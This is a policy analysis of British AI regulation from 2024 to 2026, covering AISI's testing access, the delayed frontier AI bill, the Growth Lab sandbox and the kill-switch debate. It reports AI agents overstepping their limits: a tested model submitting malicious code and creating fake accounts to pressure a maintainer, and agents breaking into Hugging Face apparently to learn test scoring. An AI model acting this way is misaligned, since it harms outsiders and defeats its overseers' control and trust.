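That month AISI discovered that its own testing had put outsiders at risk. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in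 AISI's incident* (2026) describes this as a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm. AISI had routinely given models internet access in such tests, and has stopped doing so. It published the failure itself, but a body that handles models without their safeguards needs better containment than AISI had.

### Refusals in 2024 and the American request of 2026

The first public complaint about access came in May 2024, when the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access and publish the company's reasons. Its chair, Greg Clark, said that developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models, but the published text contains no such promise. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that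 many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. The joint tests later that year partly met this objection.

In 2026 the obstacle to testing was the American government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June because of a US Commerce Department directive. The restrictions shut out foreign users but were temporary, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that the White House also began to decide that summer which organisations could use new models early, although officials described the scheme as voluntary.

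Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before. The explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official said that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that the policy was justified "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

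The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic, since AISI had missed the launch of Mythos 5.1 almost six weeks before the reversal.

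The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks negotiating with the companies and Washington to "retain access". He mentioned a meeting of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and talks at the United Nations in New York. He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement did not show whether AISI had received the models in dispute.

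### Whether access works because it is voluntary

Supporters of the arrangement argue that companies show AISI more because it cannot punish them. There is some evidence for this. Developers have given models to AISI with the safeguards off, and in 2026 AISI reported on its attempts to defeat the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI. A company that expected a fine might supply only what the law required, and some people fear that creating a new regulator would end AISI's access. The informal arrangement has also let AISI change its methods every few months without waiting for Parliament.

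But companies have other reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from specialists, some with access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and they would still want this if Parliament made access compulsory. Bank supervisors have strong legal powers, yet they still have frank, informal conversations with banks. Voluntary access may have helped AISI get started, but AISI's record does not show that companies would have cooperated less under a legal duty.

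The argument against relying on goodwill is that a company has the most reason to refuse testing when it matters most, for example when it is rushing to match a rival or suspects that the results will be bad. The public may never learn that AISI asked to see the model. Labour took office in July 2024 with a plan to make the companies' agreements binding, which was meant to address this weakness.

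The events of September 2026 are weaker evidence for a British law than they first appear. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, so a duty that applied to models on sale in Britain would probably not have covered it. Under a broader duty, a British order would still have conflicted with the wishes of the American government, which had already used export restrictions that summer. Britain's problem was its dependence on American companies and permission, and ministers solved it through diplomacy.

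The refusals of 2024 and the dispute about Gemini 2.5 make a better case for legislation, because the companies made those choices themselves. A modest law could require a developer to give reasons for refusing a test, which would have given MPs the information they asked for in 2024. Ministers would know what AISI had not tested, although the law would not guarantee access to every American model.

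## The promise of a frontier AI law and its postponement, July 2024 to mid-2026

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This would be a frontier AI law, since it would cover a few developers and not the many businesses that use AI. Labour did not explain what the companies would have to do, who would enforce the rules or when they would begin.

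Labour won, and the new government set out its programme in the King's Speech on 17 July. It promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Ministers listed about 40 bills with the speech, none of them on AI. The pledge still concerned the same companies, but ministers were now committed only to looking for a suitable law.

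### Peter Kyle's plan for binding tests

On 26 July the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government remained committed to AI legislation and promised that it would "shortly launch a consultation on these legislative proposals", according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025), an article by the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney. Kyle also wanted a law requiring frontier developers to release their safety data.

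On 6 November 2024, the day after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. It would also turn AISI, then a directorate of his department, into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Kyle thought the voluntary arrangement was working well, but he wanted AISI to have the independence to act for the public. He expected to legislate within a year.

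The Bletchley text was too vague for a court to enforce, and the Seoul commitments let each company set its own limits on risk. To make these agreements binding, Parliament would therefore have had to write new duties, for example on how long before release a developer must hand over a model.

Independence would have given AISI some protection from sudden changes of direction by ministers, such as Kyle's own decision in February 2025 to rename the institute and narrow its remit. But AISI would still have needed the duties on developers to deal with one that refused a test, and the government never published a draft of those duties.

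### Delays and a wider bill in 2025

In February 2025 Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas but now did not expect it before the summer. One source said there were still no firm proposals for the bill's contents.

By then the government was talking about AI mainly as a source of growth. On 13 January Keir Starmer, the prime minister, had launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford covering areas such as data centres and the use of AI in public services. Starmer said that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. This was close to the position of the previous government, which had said that countries would need to legislate once they understood the risks better. The plan also encouraged regulators to take more risks. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent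 Masons' *King's Speech*, recalls that it suggested an overcautious regulator might lose some or all of its functions to a bolder body.

On 11 February Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, the successor to Bletchley and Seoul. About 60 countries signed it, including China. The British government objected that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The objection about security makes the refusal poor evidence that ministers had turned against regulation. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reports that Kyle was still warning at the Munich Security Conference that month that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

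The Guardian's anonymous sources explained the delay differently. They said ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The timing fits their account. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, and Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the Paris summit. Britain was also in a weak position to act alone. Ritchie and colleagues point out that it lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Still, American policy cannot be the whole explanation, because the bill had missed its Christmas target before Trump took office.

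In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the AI bill would be delayed by at least another year. Ministers had first planned a short bill on large language models that would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing. Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that also covered copyright, and he intended to introduce it in the next session of Parliament. The session that had begun in July 2024 was unusually long, and the next one did not open until May 2026.

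Ministers had a political reason to combine the subjects in one bill, because peers had spent months fighting the government over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. But combining them meant that progress on testing a few powerful models depended on settling a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries, which ministers had not yet done.

Starmer moved Kyle to the business department in September 2025 and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. When she took over, the government had not published proposals for the bill it had promised.

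### The consultation that never appeared

Kyle had promised to consult before legislating, so MPs and peers kept asking when they would see the consultation paper, and the answers became vaguer each time.

| Date | Minister | On the consultation | On the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Peter Kyle | The government would "shortly launch" it | The government remained committed to legislation |
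| 21 July 2025 | Lord Vallance | In preparation, with no date | A "more widespread AI Bill", which it would be wrong to rush |
| 17 November 2025 | Baroness Lloyd | Parliament would hear about the timing of "any consultations" | She could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill" |
| 19 January 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | No mention | The government does not speculate about future sessions |
| 16 July 2026 | The minister answering in the Lords | No mention | The government would act on gaps "if we need to" |

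Vallance, the science minister in July 2025, had previously been chief scientific adviser, and the Conservatives had cited his warning against hasty regulation in their white paper. According to Olney, he had recently repeated Kyle's statement of commitment from the year before, word for word. In the exchange recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), he said the planned legislation would prepare the country for AI security risks and make its laws "ready for the age of AI". The second purpose could cover almost anything, and was much broader than a rule for a handful of companies. He told Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, that the consultation would be about a bill that "would go across" AI. When the Labour peer Viscount Stansgate asked whether both Houses could examine a draft bill first, Vallance promised widespread engagement but did not agree to publish a draft.

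Some people outside government still expected the consultation to open that autumn. MLex reported in *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* that the Ada Lovelace Institute thought a draft law could appear as early as April or May 2026 if the consultation opened in late October. On 21 October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) instead asked the public for views on a plan to relax existing rules for companies that wanted to test AI products.

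By November, Baroness Lloyd of Effra had taken over the subject in the Lords. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), she reminded peers that "AI is already regulated in the UK" and cited regulators' trial schemes and the new plan as evidence that the system was keeping up. When Lord Holmes complained that the government was waiting to see what happened, just as the Conservatives had, she did not mention duties on frontier developers.

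Narayan, the AI minister, went further in December, when he asked MPs to tell him of any gaps in existing regulation. This left MPs to show that a new law was needed. The previous government had already identified one gap in February 2024, the lack of clear duties on developers of highly capable models, and Labour had won an election promising to fill it. In January 2026 an MP asked what progress the department had made on an AI bill and what timetable it had set. Narayan's written answer, published by Parallel Parliament, gave no date and did not commit to the bill.

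Lloyd and Narayan had a procedural reason to say little about the bill, since it had no slot in the next session. But the lack of a slot didn't prevent the department from publishing a consultation.

By July 2026, two years after Kyle said a consultation would follow shortly, ministers had published no consultation paper on the bill. This made the promise easier to abandon, because a consultation would have shown which companies the government wanted to cover and what it wanted them to do. Ministers would then have been expected to publish a response and explain any retreat. Both the short bill and the wider one disappeared without a public text to compare with the pledge.

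### How the AI Growth Lab would relax existing rules

In October 2025, DSIT published a plan for an AI Growth Lab, which the government promoted in *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*. The Lab would be a sandbox with stronger legal powers than most earlier British schemes. In an advisory sandbox, a regulator helps a firm understand and follow the existing rules, whereas the Growth Lab would let the government suspend or change some of those rules for the firm during a trial.

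DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the call for evidence on the plan, gives radiology as one example. Regulations on medical radiation require a registered health professional to take legal responsibility for each X-ray or scan, including its interpretation. An AI system can flag a possible tumour or draft a report, but it cannot hold a professional registration, so it cannot take over the task. Nearly 750,000 imaging cases waited more than four weeks for a report in the year before May 2026, and the government hopes automation would reduce the backlog.

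A trial of AI that reads scans on its own would probably go as follows, judging by the call for evidence and the later guidance in UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026):

1. Officials identify the rule that stands in the way, in this case the requirement for a human professional to interpret the scan.
2. Ministers make secondary legislation that sets up a sandbox for this kind of product and allows a temporary change to the rule.
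3. Companies apply. Those that succeed receive a licence with conditions, such as limits on the trial and a duty to report results.
4. The companies use their systems with real patients under supervision. All other rules still apply, patients keep their normal rights to redress, and the supervisors can stop the trial at any time.
5. Officials study the results. Ministers can then let the old rule return, or ask Parliament to approve secondary legislation that changes it permanently for everyone.

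The last step matters most to companies outside the trial. Ministers want to avoid a "cliff-edge", where a product works well in the sandbox but becomes unlawful when the trial ends. Using secondary legislation means less scrutiny, because Parliament can normally only accept or reject it, not amend it. DSIT asked respondents whether a successful trial would justify this shortcut.

DSIT also proposed "red lines", rules that no sandbox could relax, including protections for consumers and workers, fundamental rights, intellectual property and safety. The radiology trial is hard to reconcile with the safety red line, since the rules it would relax exist to protect patients. Ministers could reply that a limit on radiation is a safety rule and a requirement about who reads the image is not. But that requirement is arguably a safety rule too, because software could miss a cancer, so the legislation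 would need to define the red lines much more precisely.

The government had not decided who would run the Lab. A single team in central government could use AISI's knowledge of coming advances and handle products that cross several sectors. Alternatively, each sandbox could have a lead regulator, which would suit heavily regulated fields such as medicine, where the regulator already has the expertise.

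The call for evidence was open for eleven weeks, until 7 January 2026. One question asked how much easier the Lab would make it to develop or adopt AI. Respondents could choose "much easier", "somewhat easier", no effect or "don't know", but had no option to say it would make this harder. Other questions invited them to describe disadvantages. DSIT promised to publish a summary of the responses. When an MP asked in May whether it planned to publish a response, the department replied only that the evidence would inform further policy, in a written parliamentary answer on 5 June.

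Three days later the government launched a weaker version that needed no new law. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026) says that four regulators, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the ICO, would advise firms testing AI in legal services. The firms' legal duties would stay the same, and taking part would not count as approval of their products. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026) shows that applications were open by 3 August.

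### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The full Growth Lab needs an Act of Parliament, because ministers can't suspend legal requirements without statutory authority. In March 2026 Lloyd told the Lords that the government intended to legislate. Holmes called the Lab "an excellent intervention" but asked why ministers would not introduce one AI bill for the whole economy instead of proceeding "Bill by Bill". Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026) records Lloyd's answer that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. The chancellor announced the sandbox legislation in the 2026 Mais Lecture, an annual speech on economic policy.

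The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 opened the session for which Kyle had planned his comprehensive bill, but it contained no AI bill. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) called the absence "conspicuous". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) made a similar point about technology policy, which the government had spread across several bills. The sandbox powers went into the Regulating for Growth Bill, as it is named in the official list reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Ministers, who in 2024 had stated an aim to regulate frontier developers, presented the growth bill in 2026 as a way to "reduce the burden of unnecessary regulation through innovation".

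*The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (UK government, 2026) describe sandbox powers that would cover the whole economy. Ministers could use them for new medicines, crewless ships and defence technology as well as AI. For AI, the government promises only to explore sandboxes for products that cross sectors. The notes do not propose any duty on frontier developers or any powers for AISI.

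The other measure would strengthen the growth duty, which already requires many regulators to consider economic growth in their decisions. The stronger duty would apply to a list of leading regulators, such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive. Ministers could issue "strategic steers" on what growth means in a regulator's field, and regulators would have to report on what they had done. The government says that regulators must still put their core duties first and that the bill "is not about deregulation". Dowden expects the steers to be controversial in the Lords because they could weaken regulators' independence.

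The white paper proposed a duty on regulators to consider its AI principles, but no government introduced it. If the new bill passes as described, regulators will have a stronger duty to promote growth when they deal with AI, but no duty to consider those principles. They will still have their existing duties on safety or equality, which are strong in some sectors.

The bill moved slowly. In a July 2026 progress report, the Treasury still described it as a future measure, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report (July 2026)* (2026). On 7 September a new chancellor, John Healey, promised that the sandbox powers would be "ready to deploy next year", according to the UK government's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*. The powers would then be ready nearly two years after DSIT first asked for evidence.

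### The government's reasons and its critics' replies

Ministers most often argued that each use of AI should be left to existing regulators. That argument is mostly irrelevant to a frontier AI law, because Labour had promised to regulate a few developers and could still have left every hospital, bank and employer under its existing regulator. Vallance partly accepted this in July 2025, when he said that some aspects of AI needed to be looked at "across AI generally".

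His own defence of the delay was that the technology was changing quickly and a rushed law would be a bad one. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked why the government was not moving faster if Kyle was right that hackers and fraudsters were already using AI. Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent, and cited the Online Safety Act, the Data (Use and Access) Act and the Crime and Policing Bill. These deal with online content, personal data and crime, and none requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. The speed of change was a good reason to consult carefully and to let ministers update the law's technical definitions, but it does not explain why the consultation never opened.

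The government also relied on AISI. Lloyd told peers in November 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its research would inform policy. In July 2026, in an exchange reported by Westminster Brief, a peer objected that AISI could not compel companies to cooperate. The minister replied that the government relied on AISI's advice and would legislate "where we need to". The question that day was about AI legislation, but she began her answers with the growth bill. Another peer asked whether the new prime minister supported leaving AI to existing regulators, but she did not answer that point.

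Olney argued that the solution was already clear: Parliament should put AISI on a statutory footing and give it regulatory powers. Her argument skipped some difficult choices, such as whether an institute that could punish companies would need separate enforcement staff to keep developers willing to share information. A consultation could have asked about these choices, and she was right to complain that ministers had failed to hold one.

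Growth was the government's other main concern. The King's Speech briefing said that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad because of regulatory complexity and a shortage of capital. In the November debate the Conservative peer Lord Ranger said that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in new AI firms and could cost up to €500,000 a year for a high-risk system. Lloyd welcomed his point. However, these figures concern start-ups and a comprehensive law. A law limited to the handful of companies described in Labour's manifesto would exempt nearly all start-ups, unless ministers set its threshold too low. This objection would have applied more to the wider bill that Kyle adopted in 2025 than to the short one he gave up.

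Critics could point to a YouGov poll, reported by City AM, in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator and 90% wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models. Polls like this show that a law would probably meet little public resistance. They are weaker evidence that voters would accept slower access to new models in return, or would punish a government for doing nothing.

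Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told City AM that every delay put people at risk while companies raced to build superintelligence. Clement-Jones suspected the influence of large technology companies, and said a failure to legislate on copyright would confirm it. The reported wish to please Washington and attract investment is consistent with his suspicion, but does not show that companies asked ministers to drop the frontier bill. Ministers also had their own reasons to want investment, and by the summer of 2026 they could point to a growth bill when asked about AI legislation.

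## Incidents, pressure and a narrow new power, July to December 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026 without a general election, so Labour's 2024 promise to regulate frontier developers formally still stood. The new government soon abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had spent two years on the promised AI bill. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reports that peers used an urgent question in July to press ministers on funding and strategy for AI and science.

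Several parts of government now shared AI policy. Narayan kept the AI brief, gained a seat in the Cabinet and made his statements through the Cabinet Office, while DCMS handled the rules on chatbots. Baroness Lloyd, now cyber minister, was taking the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through the Lords. A new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, leads the wider work and reports directly to Burnham. Vallance had told peers a year earlier that it would be wrong to rush an AI bill. The taskforce gives the prime minister more direct control over AI policy, but it has no legal powers, and setting it up did not revive the AI bill.

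### AI agents that broke into other systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In Washington, members of both parties responded with a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

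More reports followed in the autumn. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes how agents from American frontier companies carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. In July, a model that AISI was testing had taken unauthorised actions against outsiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, added to the pressure by resigning over what he saw as AI companies' failure to act responsibly.

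The incidents weakened two of the government's older arguments. In 2022 ministers had told regulators to concentrate on identifiable risks, and an agent acting beyond its instructions was now an identifiable risk. Ministers had also said that regulators should deal with AI where people use it. But Hugging Face was not using the agents that attacked it, and OpenAI was only testing them, so no sector regulator was obviously responsible for the case.

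They are weaker evidence for a British statute in particular. The developers were American and the government bodies were all outside Britain. A British law would have prevented these attacks only if the companies had changed how they worked worldwide to comply.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 7 September Narayan told the Commons that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, was due to present his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not think it was the "right approach". She describes the bill as a first step towards international rules and says it has little chance of becoming law.

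Ministers said they were exploring narrower measures against national security risks, cautiously admitting that the existing framework might not always be enough.

Unlike a law on existing models, a ban on superintelligence would require Parliament to define a system that nobody has built, and officials to recognise one before a developer finished it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a campaign page about an earlier proposal by Sobel, defines superintelligence by what it could do, such as escape human oversight and compromise national security on its own. Under that definition, officials would need some earlier sign of danger, such as compute use above a set threshold. Ministers could therefore reject Sobel's bill without rejecting a frontier AI law, though they did not propose one.

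### Emergency powers to shut down AI

Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment to the cyber bill that would have given the technology secretary "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* required reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system deployed by a data centre had helped to compromise an important network. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended threshold as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

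The Commons did not add these powers to the bill, and Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords. Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026) reports that he called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, and that his proposal also allowed the government to shut down data centres. ControlAI backed both politicians, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

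The government rejected the idea on 11 September. Nina Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off". The government's fuller reason, according to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available abroad or someone developed another one there.

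This is a good answer to an attack by an agent running in an American data centre, which a British minister could not shut down, but a poor one to the case in Sobel's amendment, where the minister would be able to shut down the data centre running the system. Doing so would stop that copy of the system, even if others existed.

A better objection is that a shutdown could do damage. In a Lords debate on 14 July, recorded by Westminster Brief, the government pointed out that data centres hold everything from patient records to financial systems. A minister who closed one to stop an AI agent might cut off the hospitals and banks that the power was meant to protect. This risk is a reason to keep the power narrow, perhaps limited to disconnecting one system or one customer, and to test it in advance.

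The cyber bill already goes some way towards this. It lets the government give directions when there is a risk to national security, and Lloyd's amendments in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would add a separate power for directions about particular vendors. Ministers might be able to use these powers in an emergency to order a data centre to isolate a system. But the powers were not written for runaway AI, and it would be better to establish whether they are wide enough before an emergency happens.

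### Narayan's claim that Britain had already banned superintelligence

At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan went further than rejecting Sobel's ban, claiming that Britain effectively had one already. According to Breese, he said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

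Lawyers disagreed with the second reason. John Buyers, a partner at CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can legally train a model on material it owns or has licensed, although licensing enough text for a frontier model would be difficult and expensive. If the developer copies work without permission, the owner can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

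Gregor Schmid, a partner at Taylor Wessing, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the closest that British courts have come to ruling on AI training. Getty accused Stability of copying its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy. At least on that first ruling, a company can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain.

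Copyright would also be a strange way to control dangerous AI, because it depends on who owns the training material. A developer that paid for every book and photograph could lawfully train a model capable of attacking a power station. Narayan's first reason is more accurate, but it describes a shortage that the government is trying to end with more data centres, as part of its plan for growth.

Neither reason has much to do with the summer's incidents, in which agents built by American companies reached their targets over the internet. Burnham responded at the conference by promising to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to develop a new global code. A code accepted by the United States could apply to the companies that matter most, but countries usually adopt such codes voluntarily. The code would also give ministers a reason to delay legislation at home.

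### The October statement

Narayan was much less relaxed in his written statement of 12 October, telling Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control. Collins (2026) reports an equally blunt warning in *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*.

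Narayan announced several kinds of work:

- **Stronger government systems.** Two pilots had used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and the government would extend the programme.
- **Incident response.** Officials would plan what to do when AI agents cause serious harm, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity.
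- **Verification.** The government would explore ways to check independently what developers say about their systems, including through British expertise in hardware.
- **The cyber bill.** Ministers were considering how to have organisations report near misses and how to spread the lessons of AI incidents.

The first two items are useful, and the government could begin them without new legislation. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that a major incident involving agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for. But most of the plan would prepare Britain to withstand dangerous AI. None of it would yet require developers to do anything, and only the item on the cyber bill could lead to binding duties. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, quotes the description of frontier AI as "a question of democratic power" and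 asks whether the pledges go far enough.

### What the cyber bill covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill began well before these incidents, and its main purpose is to update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. Those regulations require operators of essential services, such as electricity, transport, health and drinking water, to protect their computer systems and report serious failures. They also cover cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces. The bill adds large data centres, companies that remotely control large electricity loads, and firms that run other organisations' IT, known as managed service providers.

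Developers of AI models are not on this list. In January 2026, Narayan defended the bill's "tight" scope, saying it concentrated on services whose failure would threaten life, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. In August, Baroness Kidron and Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill covers. This was a probing amendment, meant to make a minister explain whether the existing definition already included language models and AI agents.

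The bill also treats near misses unevenly. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. The agent finds a password nobody gave it and logs in to a control system, but an engineer notices and disconnects it before anything happens. This would probably count as an "incident" under the bill, which includes events capable of harming a computer system. But the company's duty to report depends largely on actual or likely effects, and a quick disconnection may mean there were none. A data centre would have a wider duty, because it must also report an incident that could have had a significant effect.

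Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to narrow both definitions to likely or actual effects. Her amendments would have spared companies from reporting many trivial faults, but they are wrong for AI, because every other company using the same model needs to know if an agent nearly takes over a control system.

### What the new clause adds

On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper, it is meant to help the government learn how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as much broader, letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and penalise those that refuse.

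Both descriptions can be right, because the clause mainly gives ministers the power to make regulations. Smith describes the most that those regulations might do, and Telecompaper gives the reason for making them.

| Question | What the clause and the bill provide | What ministers still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | AI incidents that threaten computer systems | Which incidents and near misses count |
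| Who might have duties? | Organisations the bill regulates, and possibly their AI suppliers | Which of them, and for which systems |
| What could inspectors do? | On Smith's reading, inspect companies and have models tested | Who does the testing, when and by what method |
| What happens to a company that refuses? | Penalties | Which refusals would lead to them |

Compulsory testing would be the biggest change, since AISI can only ask for access. But a dozen sector regulators enforce the NIS rules, and few of them know how to test a frontier model. Several peers had already tried to give AISI a formal role in the bill. Lord Tarassenko's amendment, for example, would have required digital service providers to follow AISI's guidance when they rely on AI products. If regulators receive powers to order tests, they will probably need AISI to run them, which would mix its voluntary work with enforcement.

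Under the clause, these duties would exist only after ministers had written regulations, consulted on them and won a vote in both Houses. Each further measure would need the same steps, so a duty to report near misses might arrive well before a duty to test models, or without one. The steps are needed because the clause leaves so much out, and they give companies and members another chance to object.

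Smith complains that the government introduced the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes, and that they will probably have one day to debate it, on 26 October. The criticism is fair, because MPs and peers had already spent months examining the rest of the bill and will probably be unable to amend the regulations that follow. The government had also told departments in September to cut back on consultations, which makes the promise of a later consultation slightly less reassuring.

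### How far it reaches model developers

Smith argues that a developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre used its model. A January factsheet from the UK government supports this. It confirms that regulators will be able to designate the most important suppliers to essential and digital services as critical suppliers, which will then have to meet mandatory cyber requirements. The factsheet does not limit this power to British companies.

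But a developer does not automatically become a critical supplier when a regulated organisation uses its model. Under clause 12 of the bill, a regulator can designate only a company that supplies a regulated organisation directly and depends on computer systems to do so. The regulator must also believe that a failure could disrupt the service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Whether a developer can be designated therefore depends heavily on whether it supplies the model directly or through another company.

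| Situation | Likely result for the developer |
|---|---|
| A hospital buys an AI service directly from the developer and depends on it for urgent care | A regulator could designate the developer |
| An energy company uses the same model through another firm's cloud service | The direct supplier is the cloud company, so designation is much less likely |
| A data centre downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes it for anyone to run | The developer may not be supplying anything directly, so designation is doubtful |
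| A developer trains a dangerous model and keeps it inside the company | There is no supply, so no designation |

Smith's reading is weakest on open-weight models. She says their developers could be covered too, but a company that publishes a model may not know that a British data centre has downloaded it. The data centre would still have to manage the risk. The factsheet says later regulations will clarify regulated organisations' duties towards their supply chains, which could include security checks, conditions in contracts and plans for losing a supplier. Such rules could influence a developer through its customers without regulating it directly.

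Lord Ravensdale thought the power to designate suppliers was already too wide. His amendment would have stopped regulators from designating a company solely because it served a single operator. They would have had to look for risks across several sectors and consider whether the operator could manage those risks through its contract with the company. This might have excluded the supplier of a specialised AI model controlling one important power station. It would have mattered less to the largest AI developers, whose models many sectors use.

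Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States, and 11% in the EU. Such delays do harm, particularly when defenders need new models to find weaknesses before attackers do. But the British delays happened without a frontier AI law, and the EU's rate, under a comprehensive one, was only four percentage points higher. These figures are not evidence that a duty to report incidents would drive developers away, though compulsory tests before a release might have a larger effect.

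### A formal rule, but not a frontier AI law

Unlike guidance or another voluntary commitment, the clause could lead to penalties for a company that ignored regulations ministers had made under it. It is probably the first to deal with AI agents that act beyond their instructions. Smith calls it the first chance for the British state to regulate AI since the technology became widely available, but a power to regulate chatbots had already become law in April 2026.

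Labour's 2024 manifesto promised a law to regulate the handful of companies building the most powerful models, whereas the cyber bill would regulate a developer because of its customers. A small firm whose modest model helps to run a water network might therefore have duties, while a company training the world's most capable model might have none if no essential service depended on it. The clause also wouldn't cover a model that could help someone design a biological weapon, unless the danger also involved an attack on computer systems.

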